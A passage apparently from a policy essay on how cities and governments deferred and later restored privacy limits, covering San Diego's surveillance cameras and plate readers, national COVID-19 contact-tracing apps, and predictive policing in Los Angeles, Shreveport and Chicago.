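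The rule was binding and gave the city one year to review the technologies it already used, but the city soon fell behind. *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (KPBS, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the council moved the deadline to September 2026. By the time of the extension, departments had identified about 300 technologies, and the board's chair said none had been fully reviewed, according to StateScoop. Until the new deadline, most of the city's existing surveillance could continue without the approval the ordinance was meant to require.

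Two weeks after that extension, the council approved cameras and automated license plate readers at 500 locations. The readers photograph passing vehicles and add them to a searchable database. This time the police made the request, and the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight, Automated License Plate* (2023) gave the purpose as investigating and solving crimes. In November the city signed a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras. Flock Safety made the plate readers.

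San Diego's evidence for the benefits of new cameras came from the old ones, a traffic system that detectives had used without authorisation for a purpose the council had never debated. In a statement released by the City of San Diego (2023), Mayor Todd Gloria said such technology had been "proven to help quickly identify and apprehend suspects in deadly crimes". If the city had kept the old system to its original purpose, the police would have had to argue from other cities' experience. Function creep can therefore make it easier to win approval when a city later requests the technology openly.

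The 2023 approval was still better than what happened in 2016, because residents knew what the cameras were for, elected officials voted on them, and annual reports on their use were required. But the council later weakened these protections. According to the digital rights group EFF, which supported the ordinance, it cut many of the provisions meant to keep police surveillance open to the public.

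### The vote of November 2026

San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board tried to enforce the ordinance a year before the council did. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (November 2025) stated that neither the police nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. The board urged the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report. But the board can only advise, and in December the council voted 6–2 to renew the cameras and 5–3 to renew the plate readers, according to ABC 10 News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies*.

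Opposition grew during 2026, partly because residents feared that federal immigration officers could get the data. In October one councilmember who had voted for the plate readers withdrew his support, and a council committee voted to end the Flock contract. On November 12, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that police investigating one of their own officers had used the readers to track the officer and a domestic violence victim with whom they suspected the officer of having a sexual relationship.

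The police department said it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that the city's policy allowed this. Critics said the policy plainly didn't. Either the department had broken the policy, or the policy allowed police to follow a crime victim's car in order to discipline an employee. Two more councilmembers changed sides, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council president then moved the annual review from December to November 16.

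San Diego's council voted 7–0 to end police use of the license plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to end use of the streetlight cameras, because the city could not separate the two systems in its contract, worth nearly $12 million (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The city is working with Flock to delete the data, except what police had already saved as evidence. The cameras will come down by February 1, 2027, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026).

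On the scale used here, San Diego has gone further than Toronto. It acknowledged the problem, passed a binding rule and stopped the practice, and the deletion would be a partial repair. The evidence for the shutdown comes mostly from the police and Flock, although anyone will be able to check easily whether the cameras have been removed.

### Deferral before and after construction

Toronto's officials had an easier job because nobody had built anything. In October 2019 they could drop the extra land and the new governing bodies from the plan while keeping the housing and the 12-acre site. In 2026 two members of San Diego's council wanted to keep the cameras but could not, because the city had bought them in one package with the plate readers. The traffic sensors had shut down with the cameras in 2020 for a similar reason. Restoring a constraint late may remove more of the benefit than necessary,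 because engineers and lawyers have by then joined the harmless parts of a system to the harmful ones.

Building a system also shifts the burden of persuasion from its supporters to its critics. Sidewalk Labs needed Waterfront Toronto's approval to go ahead, so its critics could succeed by delaying it. In San Diego, delay favoured the police, who kept using the first cameras for about two years while the public was still learning about them. The money already spent and the work of dismantling the system were further reasons to keep it, as Collingridge would have expected.

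Waiting until a system is in use lets people judge it by what it has done. Torontonians had to argue about what Sidewalk Labs might do with their data, and some of their fears may have been wrong. San Diego's council could look at solved murders, a convicted deputy, surveillance of protesters and a victim who had been tracked. Members who had defended the plate readers in 2025 changed their minds because of actual events. But some of that evidence came from harm to a victim who had not consented, and the advisory board had given the council grounds to stop a year earlier.

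The cities differed in more than timing. A private company led the project in Toronto, while San Diego's government bought its own equipment, and the two cities have different laws and police forces. Both cases are also well documented because people fought over them. Cities where nobody discovered the cameras, or where officials quietly settled the privacy rules at the start, would leave much less of a record. We therefore can't infer from these two cases how often projects return to the constraints they deferred, or whether early opposition usually works better than late opposition.

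San Diego's decision may not be final either. At the same meeting in November, the council renewed its approval of dozens of other police surveillance technologies. The ordinance sets out how to approve a surveillance system but does not ban plate readers. A later council could bring them back, and the police would then have three more years of solved cases to cite in their favor.

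## Comparison across countries: COVID-19 contact tracing

In the spring of 2020, dozens of governments wanted a faster way than telephone calls to warn people who had been near someone infected, and many turned to an app. They chose different designs and passed different laws, so comparing them comes closer to an experiment than anything in Toronto or San Diego. The comparison is still rough, because the countries also differed in other ways. Singapore's residents trust their government more than most people do, Australia had few infections for long stretches, and a country that chose a cautious app may have had cautious regulators too.

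### Two ways to find a contact

Singapore launched TraceTogether on March 20, 2020, the first national app of its kind, according to Chan (2026), in *Legal preparedness in implementing digital contact tracing apps*. The design is centralised, because a government server can identify the people whom a user has met:

1. A user registers with a phone number. The server stores it and gives the phone a supply of temporary codes that only the server can decode.
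2. Phones near each other swap codes over Bluetooth, and each keeps a log of the codes it has received.
3. When a user tests positive, officials send a PIN. The user enters it, and the phone uploads its log.
4. The server turns the codes back into phone numbers, and officials call those people.

Apple and Google offered a decentralised alternative called exposure notification. Germany, England and Wales adopted it, as did Norway after its first app failed:

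1. The phone makes a new random key each day and uses it to generate short codes, which it changes every few minutes. The user does not register a name or number.
2. Phones near each other swap these codes and store them for about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can upload the phone's own daily keys, but not the codes it has received from others.
4. Every other phone downloads those keys, works out which codes they would have produced, and looks for them in its own log. If it finds a match, it warns its owner.

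Suppose an infected woman has met 20 other users. In the first design the server ends up with their 20 phone numbers, while in the second it gets about 14 random keys and no information about the people she met. A detective with a court order could get the 20 numbers from the first server, but the second design makes this kind of reuse technically impossible because the operator has no record of who met whom. An investigator who seized two phones might still be able to show that they had been close together.

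Health officials lose the list too. Apple and Google also set conditions on the apps that used their system, including a ban on collecting location data. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload the places where they had checked in. The ban protected users if their government later decided to collect location data, but two companies had imposed it on a public health service. The design that best protected privacy therefore concentrated some power in companies that voters could not remove.

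### Two months of silence in Singapore

Too few people joined TraceTogether at first. Chan puts uptake at 25% of the population in June 2020, against a target of 75%. Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, made his promise about the data that month. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* quotes him as also saying there was "no intention" to use the app to detect breaches of existing rules. The government had made the programme compulsory for migrant workers in May. Users could ask the government to delete their data from its servers unless they had tested positive, and 47% of migrant workers had tested positive by mid-December.

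In May 2020 *MIT Technology Review* scored contact-tracing apps against a list of principles, and CSIS reports that Singapore's TraceTogether met them, including those on how much data an app collects and how long it keeps the data. Such early scores covered the app and its stated policy, not general laws like section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. The government did not amend the app's privacy statement to reflect police use until 2021.

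In late October 2020, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure the police could not use the data in a murder case. Mothership reports that his staff checked and told him that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. Ministers then debated whether to exempt the data. In early December, Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, filed a question about police use. Tan, a junior home affairs minister, disclosed the police power in his reply on January 4, 2021 (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

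The minister had therefore known for about two months that his promise was wrong, while people kept joining. In a November 2020 survey that CSIS cites, 68% of Singaporeans had high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had begun his review a month before de Souza filed the question and had always meant to come back with a correction. That may be true, but he could have corrected the promise first and reviewed the policy afterwards. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition politician Lim (2021) asked why nobody else in government had spoken up, since several ministers had given the same assurance.

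CSIS states that the police used the data as evidence in the murder case, which contradicts the government's account that they got nothing useful from it. When a member of Parliament asked when the police first accessed the data, Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, gave only the month of the murder, May 2020, so it is unclear whether the police made their request before or after Balakrishnan's promise in June.

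### Seven kinds of crime

The government admitted its error on January 8 and introduced a bill on February 1, using an urgent procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists the crimes for which the police could still use the data:

- offences involving firearms, explosives, corrosives or dangerous weapons;
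- terrorism;
- killing, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury;
- drug crimes that carry the death penalty;
- escape from custody, if the person is likely to harm others;
- kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- serious sexual assault.

An official who used the data for anything else, apart from contact tracing, risked two years in prison and a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars. These limits overrode every other law, including the code that had caused the problem. Tan added that only officers ranked inspector or above would request the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve each request.

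Lim's party supported the bill, but she found the list loosely worded. It covered serious sexual assault "such as" rape, which left open what else might count, and she wanted somebody other than the investigator to decide. Tan replied that only rape and sexual assault by penetration would qualify in this category. He also said the police would probably approach witnesses before suspects, to avoid alerting the suspects. Detectives might therefore mostly read the records of bystanders, who had joined to protect their health.

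In his best argument for police access, Balakrishnan asked who would refuse if the parents of a kidnapped child found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. Few people would, but those parents want the police to read the data, and the disputed cases are those in which the person carrying the phone does not. Tan gave a stronger example, a terrorist attack in which the records might reveal the rest of the group before it struck again. Lim doubted that the records would be complete enough to help, because people switch off Bluetooth and leave their tokens at home.

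The police appear to have gained very little from access to contact-tracing data. Shanmugam (2021) said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* in September that they had not accessed the data for investigations between February and August, and he gave the same answer the following April. On the government's own figures, if it had kept its original promise, the police would have lost only one request, which produced nothing. Nobody could have known this in advance, and a single kidnapping in which the data helped might have changed that conclusion.

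The broken promise also didn't drive users away, unlike in the earlier hypothetical example of how adoption affects coverage. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. According to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021), about 92% of residents over the age of six were enrolled by the end of April, and only 1,155 had asked to leave. But the government was making the app or token a condition of entering workplaces, schools and other public venues, so these numbers are poor evidence of consent. They do suggest that a government that can require participation loses little by breaking a promise, at least while the programme lasts.

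### What became of the data and the law

In February 2023 Singapore's government stopped issuing TraceTogether tokens but kept the system ready for a new variant. Mothership (2023) reported that the health ministry had by then deleted all identifiable data from its servers. The government still held registration details so that it could restart the system quickly. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted those details by February 1, 2024, and had dismantled the system. SafeEntry, the companion system, recorded which premises people visited.

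The police are keeping the data from the murder case indefinitely. In 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that data used in an investigation would be deleted once the court proceedings were over, so this was the second change to the terms. Keeping the data is defensible because a convicted person may challenge the verdict many years later, and the police may then have to disclose what they hold. Lim made a related point in 2021, arguing that defendants should have access to data that might clear them.

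The government's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that the rest of the data was deleted. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit, noting that deleting data from a server takes more than dragging files to a bin. About 10 million visitors also had to use the two systems, and most would have had no local representative to ask on their behalf.

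A month after announcing the deletion, the government moved to repeal the limits on police use. Ong (2024), in *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, argued that there was no data left for the limits to protect, and that it would be unwise to decide rules now for future pandemics because they would involve different technology. He said that if the government collected personal data again, it would return to Parliament "if necessary". The amending act took effect on April 9, 2024.

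Ong is right that a rule about Bluetooth records may not suit the next system. But whether detectives should read records that people hand over for their health does not depend on the technology, and Parliament had already spent a day on that question. With the limits gone, users of the next app would start without a binding rule on police access, as TraceTogether's users did in 2020. Singapore had returned to the constraint, but the binding rule lasted only about three years.

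### Norway's regulator asks for the benefit

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, came out on April 16, 2020, and collected far more data than Singapore's. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, reports that the app recorded users' GPS positions as well as their contacts and uploaded this data to a central store every 20 minutes. The store kept data for 30 days, although only the last 14 mattered for tracing. The app gathered data nationwide, but at first it sent alerts only in three test municipalities, so users in the other 353 gave up their location data without getting any warnings.

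The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which ran Smittestopp, also wanted to use the app's data to study how the population moved. It promised to anonymize the data before doing so, but launched the app before building a system for this. The app collected 9 billion GPS positions in three weeks, and the institute used none of them. Users could not consent to contact tracing without also consenting to the research. Before the launch, a national ethics committee had advised the institute to separate the two.

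European law requires a written risk assessment before a project like this begins. The institute completed its assessment three days before the launch, when it was too late to change the design, and dealt with human rights briefly: "The societal benefits outweigh the right to respect for private life." It argued that a more targeted measure would let the government lift other restrictions. This is the shift described earlier, from treating a right as a limit to weighing it against benefits, but here the institute had not measured the benefits.

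In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority did ask for that measurement. EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) reports its reasoning, which follows the proportionality test. The app was highly invasive, so it was lawful only if it did enough good. About 14% of people aged 16 or over were using it, infections were rare, and the institute had admitted it could not yet tell whether alerts reached the right people. The authority also noted that other countries traced contacts without GPS. It announced that it intended to ban the app temporarily, and the institute stopped collecting data and promised to delete what it had.

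The institute's director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed. In the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), she warned that the country had no vaccine or immunity and was losing time it needed to prepare for the next wave. Early analyses of the app's data had also shown that people began keeping less distance around May 10, which was useful to know. She had a point about testing, because nobody can check an app's alerts when hardly anyone is infected, but that argument supports a trial in the three municipalities rather than tracking people everywhere else.

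Norway's Coronavirus Commission, which later reviewed the country's response, criticised the government for skipping public consultation on emergency measures. It said that a government with no time to consult beforehand should do so afterwards. The *Oslo Law Review* article notes that the regulation behind Smittestopp took effect three weeks before the app launched, so there had been time to consult.

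### Australia passes a law first

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, was centralised too, but the government set binding limits from the start. The health minister issued them as an order in April 2020, and Parliament turned them into a statute in May. According to the Attorney-General's Department, users had to consent before anyone uploaded their data, nobody could force another person to install the app, and the government had to delete all centrally stored data at the end of the pandemic. Breaking the rules was a crime. Lim reminded Singapore's Parliament that Australian police could not use the data for other investigations. Tan answered that every country is different and that Singapore's approach had made it exceptionally safe.

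The minister closed COVIDSafe on August 16, 2022. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) says the department deleted all the data within seven weeks. The privacy regulator, OAIC, checked and confirmed the deletion (OAIC 2022). The department's report to Parliament also says the regulator found that the department had met "all" its privacy obligations, but OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* says it complied with "most aspects" of the relevant section. The difference looks minor, since the regulator was satisfied on the main point, but it shows why an outside check is worth having.

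The privacy of COVIDSafe users was also easy to protect because officials made so little use of the app. More than 7.9 million people registered, but only 792 infected users uploaded their data, or about one for every 10,000 registrations. Those uploads identified 2,829 potential close contacts, so detectives would have found little in the database even if the law had let them search it. Information Age's *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* puts the cost at 21 million Australian dollars, or roughly 7,400 per potential contact.

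The check-in apps that Australian states ran, which recorded who had visited which shop or restaurant, are a better test of the federal statute's effect because it did not cover them. In Western Australia, police investigating two serious crimes obtained records from the state's app, SafeWA. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that police refused the government's request to stop because the access was lawful. The state then rushed through a law to prevent it. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the state's auditor was also concerned about this use of the data. The federal and state databases had opposite results in the same country and year, and the clearest difference between them is that only the federal one was covered by a specific ban on police use.

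A sunset clause repealed COVIDSafe's statute 90 days after the app closed, removing both the app's legal basis and the limits on it. Australia will therefore be in much the same position as Singapore when the next app arrives, except that Australia has a record of legislating limits first.

### Israel, Germany and China

In March 2020 Israel's government let the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, use a phone-location database built for fighting terrorism to find people who had been near an infected person, without requiring anyone to install an app. The tool thus spread from security to health, the opposite of what happened in Singapore. In April the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue the tracking without a law, and the Knesset passed one in July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to infected people who did not cooperate with human tracers. The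 government brought the tracking back for a few days that November, when the Omicron variant appeared.

The Associated Press investigation *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (December 2022) reported that the Shin Bet had used the technology to send threatening texts during unrest in Jerusalem in May 2021. The texts accused people of violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, but some recipients only lived or worked nearby. The Shin Bet already had the database before the pandemic, so a court ruling on health tracking could not have removed this power.

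Germany used two kinds of system. Its official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google design and left no data for the police to request. Many states also paid for Luca, a private app that people used to check in at bars and restaurants. Luca encrypted each visit so that the health office could read it only with the venue's help, and federal law banned any use except tracing infections. When a man in Mainz died after a fall outside a pub in late 2021, the police asked the local health office for the guest list. The office and the venue released it as though there had been an infection, and detectives contacted 21 possible witnesses. After journalists exposed this, the prosecutors admitted that they had lacked a legal basis and apologised.

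The Mainz case suggests that neither law nor encryption is enough alone. The ban was as clear as Australia's and the encryption worked as designed, but the people who held the keys used them together. Corona-Warn-App was safer because nobody held such keys. The ban still made a difference, because the prosecutors had broken it and apologised, whereas the police in Western Australia had acted lawfully.

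In China, people's access to trains and buildings depended on a health code on their phones. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province, whose savings had been frozen, travelled to the city of Zhengzhou to protest, and their codes turned red as if they were an infection risk. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and five officials were punished. China's privacy law, in force since the previous November, included a purpose limitation rule, but it did not prevent the abuse, which ended after an outcry on social media. Unlike Singapore's police, who wanted to read health data, the officials in Zhengzhou falsified it, and a rule about who may see the data would not have stopped them.

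| Country | Promise | Binding rule | Reuse | Who stopped or limited it | What was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Only contact tracing | 2021 law allowing seven kinds of serious crime; repealed in 2024 | One police request, for a murder case | Parliament limited it after the disclosure | Everything except the murder-case data, by the government's account |
| Norway | Voluntary use; anonymous data for research | 2020 regulation and European privacy law | None known, but users could not refuse research | The data protection regulator | All central data, by the institute's account |
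| Australia | Only contact tracing | 2020 statute for COVIDSafe; none at first for SafeWA | Police used SafeWA records | A new state law | All COVIDSafe data, confirmed by the regulator |
| Israel | A temporary health measure | Emergency rules, then a July 2020 law | A counterterrorism database used for health | The Supreme Court narrowed it | The older security database remained |
| Germany | Only contact tracing | Federal ban on other uses | Mainz police used a Luca guest list | Prosecutors, after press reports | The law required deletion after four weeks |
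| China | Control of infection | General privacy law of 2021 | Red codes for bank protesters | City authorities, after an outcry | Phone companies promised to delete data from a related travel app |

These are only the cases that came to light, and secret use is most likely to stay hidden where courts and journalists are weakest.

### What the apps achieved and what privacy cost

The best evidence of a benefit comes from England and Wales, whose app used the decentralised design. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, from late September to the end of December 2020. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, and about 6% of the people warned went on to test positive, roughly the same rate as among contacts found by human tracers. Multiplying the number of warnings by that rate and by the likely effect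 of quarantine gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted. A second estimate, based on comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of app use, was 594,000.

The two estimates differ by a factor of two, and the second is easier to doubt because areas with more users may also have had more careful residents. The researchers matched similar areas but could not remove every such difference. Even the lower estimate is large. Kendall and colleagues (2023) later estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The app also told many uninfected people to stay at home, which hurt anyone who lost pay.

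So a government could set a strong privacy limit at the start and still get a substantial benefit. But we can't conclude that the decentralised design was more effective. Singapore's ministry credited TraceTogether and related tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half, but gave no estimate of cases averted. Australia's app failed, though the country had few cases to trace. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports in 34 countries for *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), and complained that governments had collected little evidence on whether these technologies worked.

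Some epidemiologists blamed the decentralised design for the missing evidence. A central database could show where people catch the virus and how many of those warned later fall ill, whereas exposure notification keeps the matches on people's phones. Norway's experience supports this objection. It replaced Smittestopp with a decentralised app in December 2020, and by the following autumn 5,664 people had used the new app to warn others, out of about 210,000 registered infections, or less than 3%. Nobody knows how many people received a warning. But phones in England and Wales sent the health service daily counts without names, including whether the phone had issued a warning, and researchers used these to estimate the cases averted. Norway could have collected much of the evidence it lacked without a list of who met whom.

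The *Oslo Law Review* article calls Norway's second app "harmless, but probably useless", and argues that privacy law did not require it to be so limited. Norwegians with an infectious disease already have a legal duty to name their close contacts to human tracers, and Iceland's app let infected users send their records to the tracing team. Norway could have passed a law allowing something similar. But after the first app, the public was so distrustful that an app using any personal data might have been impossible to launch. Having set privacy aside in April to get a useful app quickly, the institute could offer only a very limited one by December.

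## Audits and field trials: predictive policing

Norway's regulator stopped Smittestopp partly because nobody could show that it worked. There is better evidence on predictive policing, which uses data and statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Researchers tested the forecasts in field trials, and inspectors general, who audit public bodies, later reviewed police records in Chicago and Los Angeles.

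Privacy was on the agenda in November 2009, when the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, held the first symposium on predictive policing in Los Angeles. *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024) quotes Laurie Robinson, an assistant attorney general, asking participants, "how do we ensure that we're not overstepping?" The Justice Department funded forecasting programmes in Chicago, Los Angeles and Shreveport, Louisiana. In Chicago and Los Angeles, the police began acting on lists of named people without clear rules on how officers could use the lists or how a person could get off them.

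### Places and people

A place-based system divides a city into small squares and ranks them by the risk of crime during the next shift. It is meant to help the same number of officers prevent more crime by patrolling the right streets. PredPol, the best-known product, used the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about individuals. Los Angeles used it to predict car theft and theft from cars.

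A person-based system ranks people by the risk that they will shoot someone or be shot. A small minority of offenders commit most crimes, so the police hoped to prevent many shootings by giving a few hundred people an early warning or offer of help.

Both kinds of system learn from police records, which depend on where the police have looked. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) gives the example of officers who make many drug arrests around public housing and ignore drug use on college campuses. A model trained on those arrests would send officers back to the housing, where they would make more arrests. The problem is smaller for car theft, because victims usually report it. It is greater for lists of people that use past arrests as a factor.

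The two kinds of system also intrude differently. Flagging a square on a map brings a few hours of extra police attention to everyone who passes through it, whereas being on a list can affect one person for years. Nobody consents to being listed, so people's protection depends on limits to whom the police may list and what they may do after listing someone.

### The Los Angeles field trial

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. They adapted a model that seismologists use for the aftershocks of earthquakes, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. For each square n, 150 metres on a side, the model calculates an expected rate of crime at time t:

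λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum adds an amount for each past crime there, at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately raises the rate to 0.02, and a week later it is still about 0.015. The software ranks all the squares by this rate and prints a map of the top 20.

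The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the software separately chose squares to be patrolled, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Over 510 days, the same officers patrolled the same neighbourhoods under both methods. The design's main weakness is that one day's patrols may affect crime the next day, when officers may have the other map.

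On days when officers used the software's maps, its squares contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' squares on days when officers used theirs. The squares covered between 0.4% and 1.3% of each division. The researchers also compared the two methods in Kent, England, without sending out patrols. The software's squares there contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

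Patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. This result matters more than the software's predictive accuracy, because predicting a crime does not prevent it. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* puts the reduction at 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels. The effect of patrols using the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a reduction per thousand minutes of patrol compared with the analysts' patrols. But Mohler and colleagues report it as the effect of patrol time under the software's maps, which is a different comparison.

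The trial randomised which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time to spare, which they probably have more of on quiet days, so some of the link between more patrol and less crime may exist because less crime left more time for patrol. The results for the analysts' maps had the same problem and still showed a weaker effect, which counts in the software's favour.

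*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) points out that developers of predictive policing software co-wrote the Los Angeles study. This makes independent trials more valuable, though it doesn't mean the result is wrong.

A later study of the same experiment found no statistically significant difference in the proportion of arrested people who were from minorities when officers used the software rather than the analysts' method. This is some reassurance that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show whether arrests were fair under either method.

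### Shreveport's smaller trial

Shreveport's police ran an independent test in 2012, which the research organisation RAND evaluated. Three districts received maps of the blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime, and three others sent officers to places with recent property crime. Both groups had money for overtime. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, the police updated the forecasts monthly and based them partly on past property crimes and juvenile arrests.

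The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. Saunders and colleagues, who also carried out this evaluation, offer three possible reasons: the idea may not work, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, or some districts may not have carried out the programme as planned. With six districts and seven months of data, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of 7%. It therefore doesn't refute the Los Angeles result, but the benefit was not well established in 2014.

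### Chicago's first list

Chicago tried to make predictions about people instead of places. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology looked for people the police had arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. They also counted links to victims through one other person. In March 2013, after reviewing the resulting scores, the police put 426 people on the first version of the Strategic Subject List.

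RAND's researchers compared the 426 people on the list with others who had similar ages, arrest records, risk scores and connections but were not on it. Three of the 426 became homicide victims in the following year, a rate of 0.7%. That was more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, so the model had identified people in unusual danger. But Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and even if the police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, they would have prevented less than 1% of them.

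The list did not make people on it any less likely to be shot or killed. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use it. More than two-thirds of the presentations RAND observed at the department's management meetings did not mention it. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with people on the list, who became about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one recorded encounter with an officer.

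Being on the list also made people 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate rests on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that detectives looked at the list for suspects after a shooting. If that explains the arrests, a list that began as a forecast of who might be killed had become a source of suspects, which looks like function creep. The score depended on whether someone had been arrested with people who later became victims, which is weak evidence that the person fired a gun.

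Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. They also warn that its effect on arrests raises privacy and civil rights questions, and note that courts had not reviewed using predictions to single people out for more police attention.

### What Chicago's inspector general found

The list grew far beyond a few hundred people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that by July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people. The later models scored everyone the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a non-violent offence such as speeding. They could not score people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for victims, so the programme could not warn some of the people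 it was meant to protect.

Many scores were also out of date, because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, when they introduced a successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Changes in a person's life during that time did not affect their score, and people first arrested in that period had no score.

Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the models, although a 2015 federal grant included money to evaluate version 5. When RAND published its disappointing results for version 1, the police announced that they were already using version 5. Without a test of version 5, that was not a good answer, because the police could dismiss any bad result by pointing to a newer model.

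Every officer could see the scores, whatever their job, and from March 2015 officers also wrote them into arrest reports. The county sheriff had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, and prosecutors sometimes got them with a defendant's records, although senior police staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access. The mayor's office received emails about shootings that sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score. Staff at outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use this information.

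The models also treated an arrest as proof of guilt. An arrest could raise a person's score even if a court had acquitted them. That score could lead to a "custom notification", in which the police warned the person and offered social services. Under a police order, anyone who had received such a notification could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if the earlier arrest had ended in acquittal.

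Officers' beliefs about the list made this more dangerous. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed gang membership for only 16.3%.

### Why Chicago stopped

Thomas writes that Chicago ended the programme after the inspector general raised concerns about whether it worked. The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they intended to close the programme and did so on November 1, but the inspector general's advisory did not come out until January 2020. The office's questions may have influenced the decision, since it was examining the programme before the closure, but the published findings came too late to do so.

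The end of federal funding is a better-supported explanation for the closure. The police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to build the models, and the grant period ended on September 30, 2019, a month before the closure. As late as January 2019, the police had no plan for continuing without the grant. By August they still had not obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so they could not have run it alone.

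Newspapers and broadcasters were already asking in 2014 whether the list amounted to racial profiling, and the police kept expanding it for years afterwards. Such criticism may have discouraged the police from looking for new money in 2019, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

If Chicago closed the programme mainly because of money, the closure was not a return to the constraint. The police said they might build similar models later. The inspector general recommended deleting the scores, cutting off outside agencies and writing a policy on permitted uses. These steps would create a binding rule and repair some of the harm, but as recommendations they returned to the constraint only in writing. The custom notifications continued without the models, and so did the harsher charging rules for people who received them.

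### Operation LASER and PredPol

The LAPD used PredPol alongside its own programme, Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). LASER began in one area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by late 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, in which a doctor removes a tumour with little harm to the patient. In this comparison, some residents are the tumour, unlike in Bostrom's surgery metaphor, in which everyone at risk is the patient.

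LASER had a map of zones with frequent gun crime and a list of "chronic offenders". Analysts rather than software drew the zones. People got onto the list through points:

- five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record;
- one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years.

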